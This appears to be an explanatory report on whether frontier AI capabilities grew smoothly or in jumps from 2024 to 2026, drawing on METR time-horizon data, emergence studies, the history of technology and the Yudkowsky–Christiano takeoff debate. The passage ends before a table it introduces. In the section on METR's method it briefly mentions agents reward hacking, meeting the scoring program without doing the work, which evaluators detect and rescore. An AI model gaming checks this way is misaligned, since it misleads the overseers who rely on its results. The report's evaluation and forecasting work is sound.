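# Smooth and sudden change in frontier AI capabilities, 2024 to 2026

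## What counts as a jump in AI capability, and why it matters for adaptation

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest measured ability when released. Their abilities have grown quickly since 2024, and researchers disagree about how predictable that growth has been. The disagreement matters because many plans for living with powerful AI rely on society adapting as new abilities appear, with hospitals retraining staff, software firms fixing their weak points, and legislatures writing rules. Such plans assume that people can see an ability coming early enough to prepare. Whether they could do so from 2024 to 2026 depends partly on what counts as a jump, a term people use in several ways.

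### Models, training compute and benchmarks

A general-purpose model learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing computer code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. They first pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it general knowledge from text, images and other data. They then refine it in post-training, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Many developers also add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop so that it can complete tasks with many steps. Much of the recent gain has come from reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length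 before they answer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the most compute-intensive models, it has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year, according to an estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite. The two effects multiply, so the effective compute behind frontier models may grow ten- to thirtyfold in a year. Fast improvement is therefore normal, and a jump has to be clearly faster than that.

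A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as GPQA Diamond, a collection of graduate-level science questions. Benchmarks let researchers compare models released years apart, but they become less useful as scores approach the maximum, a problem called saturation. Leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in subjects from chemistry to law, so it no longer distinguishes one good model from another. Scores can also mislead if the questions were in a model's training data. These problems grow as models become more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

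METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is not capped at 100%. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model should complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR originally estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Its revised estimates in early 2026 were much faster, and the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts them closer to tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Seven months is still a convenient figure for worked examples.

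To judge whether a new model is surprising, researchers draw a trend line through the best earlier results and extend it. They usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that a straight line on such a chart means exponential progress. Capabilities may therefore be changing rapidly even when the line looks steady.

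### Four patterns of change

Steady exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. A horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months reaches about 35 hours after three years without ever departing from its earlier trend. Someone who checks once a year will be startled each time, though they could have predicted each value by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for hyperbolic growth, a related pattern in which the growth rate itself keeps rising along a single curve.

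A level jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend, after which the old pace may resume. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace. The table compares both with a steady exponential, using invented time horizons in hours. All of them start at one hour with a seven-month doubling time.

| Months from the start | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
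| Fourfold level jump at month 14 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Slope change: doubling time halves after month 14 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

At month 28, the level jump and the slope change both give a horizon of 64 hours, so a planner can't distinguish them from a measurement on that date alone. Planners need to know which occurred because they can correct for a level jump by moving the old forecast line up, whereas a slope change makes forecasts from the old line less accurate each month.

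A jump in level and a change in growth rate can also happen together. In 1987, the record for the highest temperature at which any material superconducts jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, and the pace of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* discusses another jump, the height of the first great Egyptian pyramid, and remarks that the change in growth rate seems more basic and the discontinuity "just the start of it". *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers eight candidate curves. One consists of two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, so it can fit a shift in level, a change in slope, or both.

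A smooth rise in capability can also have sudden effects when it crosses a practical threshold. Suppose an employer has a use for AI only if it can do a full eight-hour day of work unsupervised. On the steady exponential in the table, nothing changes for that employer until month 21, when a great deal changes even though the curve has no kink. Reliability produces the same effect, because modest gains on each step of a long job can greatly increase the chance of finishing it. If a job has 20 steps and every one must go right, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes about 1% of jobs. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

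One response is to call such a jump an artefact of the scoring and look for a smoother measure. That helps forecasters if they find the measure beforehand. It helps everyone else less, because people usually pay for, or fear, the finished job. Bengio and colleagues give a real case in which overall performance rose steadily but models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. They see this as a problem for planning, because nobody can yet reliably predict when strategically important abilities will appear this way.

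### Measuring a jump in months

Comparing jumps across different tests requires a common unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology, measures a jump by how long the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Five of those years have already passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

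AI Impacts set its lower bar at ten years and its upper bar at a hundred. Those bars are of little use for frontier AI, where the record of time horizons goes back only to 2019, and months are the more natural unit. For anything that doubles at regular intervals, the sum is

lead in months = doubling time × log₂(measured value ÷ value on the trend line).

In the table's level jump, the new model's horizon is four times what the trend predicts for its release date. If horizons double every seven months, the model is two doublings, or 14 months, ahead. That lead stays at 14 months as long as the old pace holds. With the slope change, the lead grows from 14 months at month 28 to 21 months at month 35. Whether the lead stays constant or grows therefore helps distinguish a level jump from a slope change. On an index that rises by a steady number of points each month, the lead in months is the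 gap in points divided by the monthly gain.

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends heavily on the trend one assumes. The SS Great Eastern, an exceptionally large nineteenth-century ship, was some 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one expects hyperbolic growth. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that the choice of extrapolation is a matter of judgment. The choice also matters for AI. A fourfold lead equals 14 months of progress if the doubling time is seven months, but only about seven months of progress if it is 3.6 months.

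The other difficulty is measurement error, which makes a single model's score above the trend weak evidence of a jump. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. A doubling in two months puts it five months ahead of a seven-month trend, and less than two months ahead of the faster one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifted every model's horizon by the same factor would not affect a comparison with the trend, but an error mainly in the longest tasks would,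 because those tasks determine the newest model's score.

### Smooth against inputs, abrupt against the calendar

AI capability can also be plotted against inputs such as compute, rather than against time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), rests on an assumption of "approximate continuity", which is that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The plan does not assume that capabilities will rise smoothly over time.

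In a hypothetical case, each tenfold increase in inputs doubles the time horizon. If inputs grow tenfold every seven months, the time horizon also doubles every seven months. If AI systems then take over so much of the research that inputs grow tenfold every two months, the trend plotted against inputs would not change, but the trend plotted against dates would turn sharply upward. The time horizon would grow eightfold in six months, compared with less than a doubling at the old pace.

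This may already be happening. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own work is probably the main reason the fast pace has continued. Cotra estimates, very roughly, that doubling the pace would take a tenfold boost to research labour, because experiments also need chips. Cotra compares this boost to putting researchers in a "time warp bubble" where they live through ten days for each day outside.

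Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and yields still more capable models. Progress can therefore speed up because effort grows faster or because each unit of effort produces more progress, and Davidson thinks both have happened in recent years. Only a sharp rise in progress per unit of effort would count against DeepMind's assumption, even if a surge in effort produced results that looked abrupt to the public.

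Shah and colleagues accept this and propose using AI to speed up safety work too, so that preparation keeps up with capability. That may work inside a laboratory. But most of society is outside the laboratory and its procedures take calendar time, so calendar time is the measure that matters for adaptation. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI matching human diagnosticians in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors.

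### Three conditions for tolerable surprises

DeepMind's plan can work without perfect predictions of AI progress. Shah and colleagues regard sudden improvements as acceptable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. But the less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins a developer must keep, and beyond some point those margins become impractical.

By "not too large" they mean that a model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. A model that does the task unreliably is less dangerous because the harms they worry about most require complex plans, which fail if any part fails. Judging past models by this standard means checking how many months ahead of trend each one came and whether its predecessor could do the task at all.

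The frequency of surprises matters because a developer can respond to an occasional one with a crash effort but cannot sustain crash efforts all the time. Adaptation therefore depends on the interval between surprises and whether the developer finishes responding to one before the next arrives.

A surprising jump is general if it improves abilities across the board. If a model suddenly improves at only one narrow task, its other weaknesses will probably still limit it in real work. Evidence of a general jump would therefore be scores rising together on unrelated tests, or a rise in an index that combines many tests.

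Shah and colleagues attach no numbers to these conditions, which they wrote for a company planning its own safeguards. Applied to society at large, the conditions omit the pace of change. Steady exponential progress with a very short doubling time contains no surprises and so meets all three, yet it may still be too fast for every institution that has to respond to it. A separate test is needed to compare the pace of progress with the time adaptation takes.

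Predictability matters most to plans that rely on recovery and resilience. These plans accept that some harm will occur and count on society to absorb it, repair the damage and be better defended next time. Governments that start building such defences too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A dependable trend eases this dilemma by giving planners a date to work back from. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build and horizons double every seven months. Horizons will grow almost elevenfold during the work, but the builders can know this on the first day and design for the capabilities expected by the end. If an unforeseen level jump of 14 months happens on the day they start, they have only ten months to finish. If the doubling time halves that day instead, they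 have twelve months, and the next defence will also have to be ready in half the time.

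## Reasons from theory and technological history to expect smooth progress or jumps

When a new model scores above the trend, an observer has to judge how much of the gap is noise and how much is a real jump. That judgment depends partly on how common the observer expected jumps to be. Before researchers had much data on frontier AI, they argued for years about what to expect, based on general principles and the history of other technologies.

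### Many research streams and broad benchmarks

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind begin their case for approximately continuous progress by pointing out that thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into improving general AI capabilities. An effort that large splits into many streams of work on separate subproblems, and the effect of a breakthrough in one stream depends on how the streams combine.

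Some subproblems are complements, meaning that a useful system needs all of them solved, so a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. A model that suddenly writes much better code still can't finish a software project if it loses track of the goal halfway through. Other subproblems are substitutes, meaning that progress on one can stand in for progress on another. Total progress is then a sum of partly independent contributions, which is proportionally steadier than any one of them. If 100 fully independent contributions each add one unit of progress a year on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, the total averages 100 units with a standard deviation of only 10. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which makes a single transforming insight harder to find as a field matures.

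The argument is sensitive to how independent the streams are. If each pair of streams in the example had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 10 to 33. A training method that works on many kinds of task at once would correlate the streams in this way. Shah and colleagues claim only that the streams are "at least partially decorrelated". They allow that a radically different training technique could bring a discontinuous improvement, though they think it unlikely.

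If gains do average out, scores on tests that cover many skills should be predictable. Shah and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who predicted aggregate scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, from training compute. The error was up to 20 percentage points when Owen extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of the model's compute.

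Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that three underlying components account for most of the variation in scores on eight standard benchmarks. The first looks like general competence, and it rises smoothly with compute across five orders of magnitude and many model families. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests.

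These results support continuity in general ability, but Owen's margin of error is wide for a planner. A forecast of 60% with a possible error of 20 points covers 40% to 80%. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute described earlier, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so someone who wants about a year and a half of notice faces this much uncertainty. All three studies also predate the spread of reasoning models, so they can't show whether the same regularities held after that change in training.

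### What the history of technology suggests

The averaging argument should apply to any technology that many people are trying hard to improve, so history can test it. AI Impacts looked for cases of sudden progress using its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. It then chose measures for which data existed, which gave it 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers extended each trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and recorded every point that met the ten-year threshold. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to put the new point outside any plausible continuation.

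| Size of discontinuity | Number found | Number judged robust | Trends with at least one | Trends with at least one robust case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 14 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events account for the 14 large, robust discontinuities, because one event can break several trends. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. This is roughly an upper bound, since AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

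Grace (2020), who led the work, also reports that about 14% of all the progress in these trends came from large, robust discontinuities. This is compatible with the low rate of discontinuities per year because many of the records cover long periods in which little happened. Frontier AI makes a great deal of progress in a year, so the rate per unit of progress may be a better guide than the rate per year.

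Discontinuities were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, against 0.7 for all other trends. Designers can improve one feature a lot more easily if they can neglect the others. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles high when the earlier record was around one mile, but its payload was small and it could hit only city-sized targets. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance had no discontinuity equal to a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. That fits DeepMind's expectation that broad measures move more smoothly, though six is a small sample.

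Some jumps happened when smooth trends crossed a threshold. Aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If they had had the range to cross the Atlantic then, they would have been only six years ahead of ocean liners. They gained that range in 1919, when they were already about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing speed jumped. Grace thinks someone watching the separate trends in rocket speed and range could have predicted the similar jump that missiles caused in 1957. This is a reason to track AI's component skills, such as reliability, as well as its performance on whole jobs.

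AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect fewer jumps in the things people care about most. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. Nuclear weapons partly fit this pattern. They brought about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but no clear advance in cost-effectiveness. A government worried about misuse still has to consider power as well as price.

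Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, a jump makes further fast progress more likely, and planners who see one should not assume that the old growth rate will return.

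The main difficulty in applying this history to AI is that it counts only large jumps. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose 2012 success helped start the deep learning boom, was a few years ahead of its trend, and a 2008 chess program was about four years ahead, which Grace found "eye-catching" in such a smooth series. Neither was far enough ahead to count, and a jump of one or two years would fall far below the threshold. Yet a two-year jump in time horizon means an elevenfold increase if horizons double every seven months, and about a hundredfold increase if they double every 3.6 months. A regulator who needs two years to write a rule would lose all of that time. The low base rate for jumps of a century is therefore very weak evidence about the jumps that matter for adaptation. AI Impacts did not count those smaller jumps, and Grace lists their distribution among the open questions.

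### Insight, recursion and the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, has long argued that intelligence may not follow the usual pattern of gradual change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. In his essays from that year, Yudkowsky emphasized insight, where one idea opens up many abilities, and recursion, where an AI improves the process that produces AI.

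Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted in a 2018 essay that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the economy. In 2021 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the arguments for smooth progress and for jumps directly with each other.

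Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will exist but denies that they must have a proportionate effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of their impact on the world. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. The clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, whose multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical, but after 10,000 generations the first reaction has shrunk to about a 22,000th of its starting size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

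Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in the human sense, so their uselessness is little guide to what happens when engineers aim at usefulness from the start. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows what is possible, because a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced an ability that extended to domains as remote as nuclear engineering. Designs with that property therefore exist, he argues, and AI developers could find one. The disagreement is largely about whether such a compact core of general intelligence remains to be found, or whether developers will reach generality through a long series of products that each work a little better.

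They also disagree about how investment affects the chance of sudden gains. Christiano thinks large, sudden gains come more easily in areas where few people have invested, such as the board game Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. He expects investment to reach the trillions by the time AI is close to transforming the world, leaving fewer easy gains to surprise people. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as advances that surprised gradualists. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the AlphaGo jump. Later, the two men discussed EfficientZero, a system reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought that result, if true, would contradict Christiano's view, though he credited another finding as "an iota of evidence"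 for it.

Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with AI speeding up programming substantially well before it could take over research. Since then, many usable models have appeared and time horizons have doubled every few months, which looks more like his forecast than like a leap from useless to superhuman. This does not settle the argument, because Yudkowsky's more confident claims are about what happens after AI passes some higher threshold. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near its old path until very late, so steady growth would fit his view too.

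Christiano concedes that an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, and then changed course. This matters for policy because such restraint could lead to a jump when it ended, unless it also limited the build-up of unused capabilities.

### How research feedback can make smooth returns look abrupt

Recursion is what would drive the surge in inputs described earlier. Shah and colleagues model it with an equation that Erdil and colleagues (2024) took from the economist Charles Jones:

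(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster, while λ describes how much extra effort helps, given that researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

As long as humans do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, c. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI research, so I becomes c × A, and the equation turns into

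dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1).

The outcome depends on r = λ/β. If r equals one, efficiency grows exponentially. If r is above one, each improvement raises the growth rate, and growth becomes hyperbolic. In both cases θ, β and λ are constant, so the returns to research effort stay smooth. That is why *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* can treat many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments as support for fast but continuous progress.

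Christiano gave a simple version in the 2021 exchange. Once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, research would run at four times its original speed after six months, eight times after nine and sixteen times after ten and a half. Every later doubling would come before twelve months had passed. Chip shortages or slow experiments would presumably break the pattern before then.

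Nobody knows whether r is above one for AI research. Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of optimisation software were above one, but the differences were not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases its growth estimates upward, and holds the stock of chips fixed, which biases them downward. A model by Davidson (2023) gave a median of three years between AI that can automate 20% of human cognitive work and AI that can automate nearly all of it.

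AI Impacts agrees that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It objects that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. That is a fair reason for initial scepticism, but it carries less weight now that AI appears to be speeding up research inside AI companies. The speed-up suggests that a loop exists, but it does not show that r exceeds one.

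### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

DeepMind's argument leaves room for jumps on narrow tasks. The best-known dispute about such jumps concerns "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23.

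Such thresholds can mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design to GPT-3's and about eight times as much compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps come mostly from the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the probability p that a model gets each token right rises smoothly with its size. If an L-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, its expected score is roughly p^L, which stays low at first and then climbs steeply, like the success rate on the 20-step job described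 earlier. A metric that counts wrong tokens gives about L × (1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises. Small tests make the effect worse, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump in performance disappeared. When they kept the strict metric but added many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing strict metrics.

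Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that the models' prediction error fell at sizes where test scores were still flat, but said this did not let them predict the size at which a score would start to rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the new work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Later studies found evidence for both sides.

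Ruan and colleagues retested several supposedly emergent abilities with many more models and found that the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from weaker models. Earlier charts had sometimes used about five models to cover several orders of magnitude, which can make a steep curve look like a break. By contrast, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved versions of models from partway through training on two broad sets of exam questions. Performance rose sharply once the models' prediction error on their training text fell below a certain level, under both continuous metrics and strict accuracy.

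Chance in training can also cause surprises. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split into a group that learned the skill and a group that did not, and the distribution of outcomes shifted continuously as models grew. A developer that trains its largest model only once gets only one draw from that distribution, so it may be able to predict the odds of success without being able to predict the result.

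In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs of each of five small models. They tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct next token in tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. This probability stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next, at a different point in each run. Larger models learned earlier and more reliably. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement.

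That result is hard to explain as an artefact of scoring. But the largest of these models had 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and the tasks were elementary. A demanding job probably draws on many such skills, and if a model learns them at different times, its overall performance could still improve smoothly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and whether an identifiable mechanism explains it. Few reported cases are dramatic even before such checks. Shah and colleagues searched for abilities that went from chance to over 90% in one step and found only a few. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task its designers had chosen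 to trip up language models. Both involved roughly a tenfold increase in compute or more, so intermediate models might have given some warning.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most academic studies of emergence vary the size of the model and keep the scaffold fixed, so they would miss a jump that came from a better scaffold or prompting method. If someone outside the laboratory discovered such a method and it worked through ordinary access to a released model, many users could gain a new ability at once, before anyone had tested it for safety.

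## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

Arguments from theory and from older technologies could not settle how frontier AI would develop, and for some years there was little data to test them against. The best-known record is now METR's series of time horizons, which covers models released since 2019. Because it expresses ability in hours of human work, it seems to give planners a trend to extend and a way to spot models that depart from it. How well it serves either purpose depends on how METR converts many passes and failures into a single number of hours.

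### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that both people and AI agents can attempt, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task consists of written instructions and a program that scores the result. The task set METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. These fall into 79 families of related tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026).

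METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. These contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no reliable human times and used an expert's estimate instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that even the measured times are probably too long, because the contractors lack the background a professional would have on each task. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might finish it much sooner.

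The AI agent gets the same instructions and runs in a scaffold that METR has adjusted on a small separate set of tasks. METR runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the agent may process. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore those runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model. METR does not use the agent's own working time to calculate the horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

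Finally, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. If p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

The left side is the log-odds of success, which equals zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the right, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is the amount by which its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting p to 50% makes the left side zero, and solving for t gives the horizon:

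t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

METR originally estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes). Suppose β is 0.6, a value invented for illustration. Because log₂(137) is about 7.1, α must then be about 4.26. A 34-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, which adds 1.2 to the log-odds and gives GPT-5 a 77% chance of success. A task of just over nine hours is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance falls to 23%. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, at about 28 minutes.

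The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Running a model again on the same task adds little information, so METR needs more tasks to measure a horizon more precisely.

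A horizon applies only to work that resembles the test tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with quite different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A hospital or court therefore cannot judge its own exposure to AI from a chart of software tasks. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

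### How the doubling time changed with the tasks

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's first paper on the method, published in March 2025. The paper also noted that progress may have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported this. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By these figures, progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the long-run rate.

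In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of those lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. The table gives the doubling times from both versions, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
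| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

On both sets of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting year moves later, as it would if the slope had changed. The evidence is weaker with the original tasks, where the interval for models since 2023 includes 196 days and is therefore consistent with no change. With Time Horizon 1.1, the interval excludes 196 days. Choosing a starting year after seeing the data can also make an acceleration look sharper than it was, and METR gave no interval for the fastest figures.

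The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth between the two versions of METR's estimates, which use largely but not exactly the same models. The changes in individual horizons came mainly from the new tasks and from random noise in the runs. The estimates for two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, though it considers them an improvement overall. It has no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so each enlargement of the suite can change the slope of the trend a little.

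METR also changed its testing software at the same time, but this had less effect. On the original tasks, the new software lowered the horizon of GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 94 to 78 minutes, but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes. Only GPT-4o and o3 had statistically significant differences in their scores. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the two sets of results were nearly identical.

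In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its calculations involving regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. The correction therefore made the recent trend slightly less steep, but horizons were still growing much faster than one doubling every seven months.

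### Individual models and the 16-hour limit

Doubling times summarise many models, but finding a jump requires examining individual models, whose horizons are much more uncertain. The table lists selected horizons. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January release and predate the March correction, so the more recent of these may be up to 20% too high. The last column converts the full width of each interval into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months.

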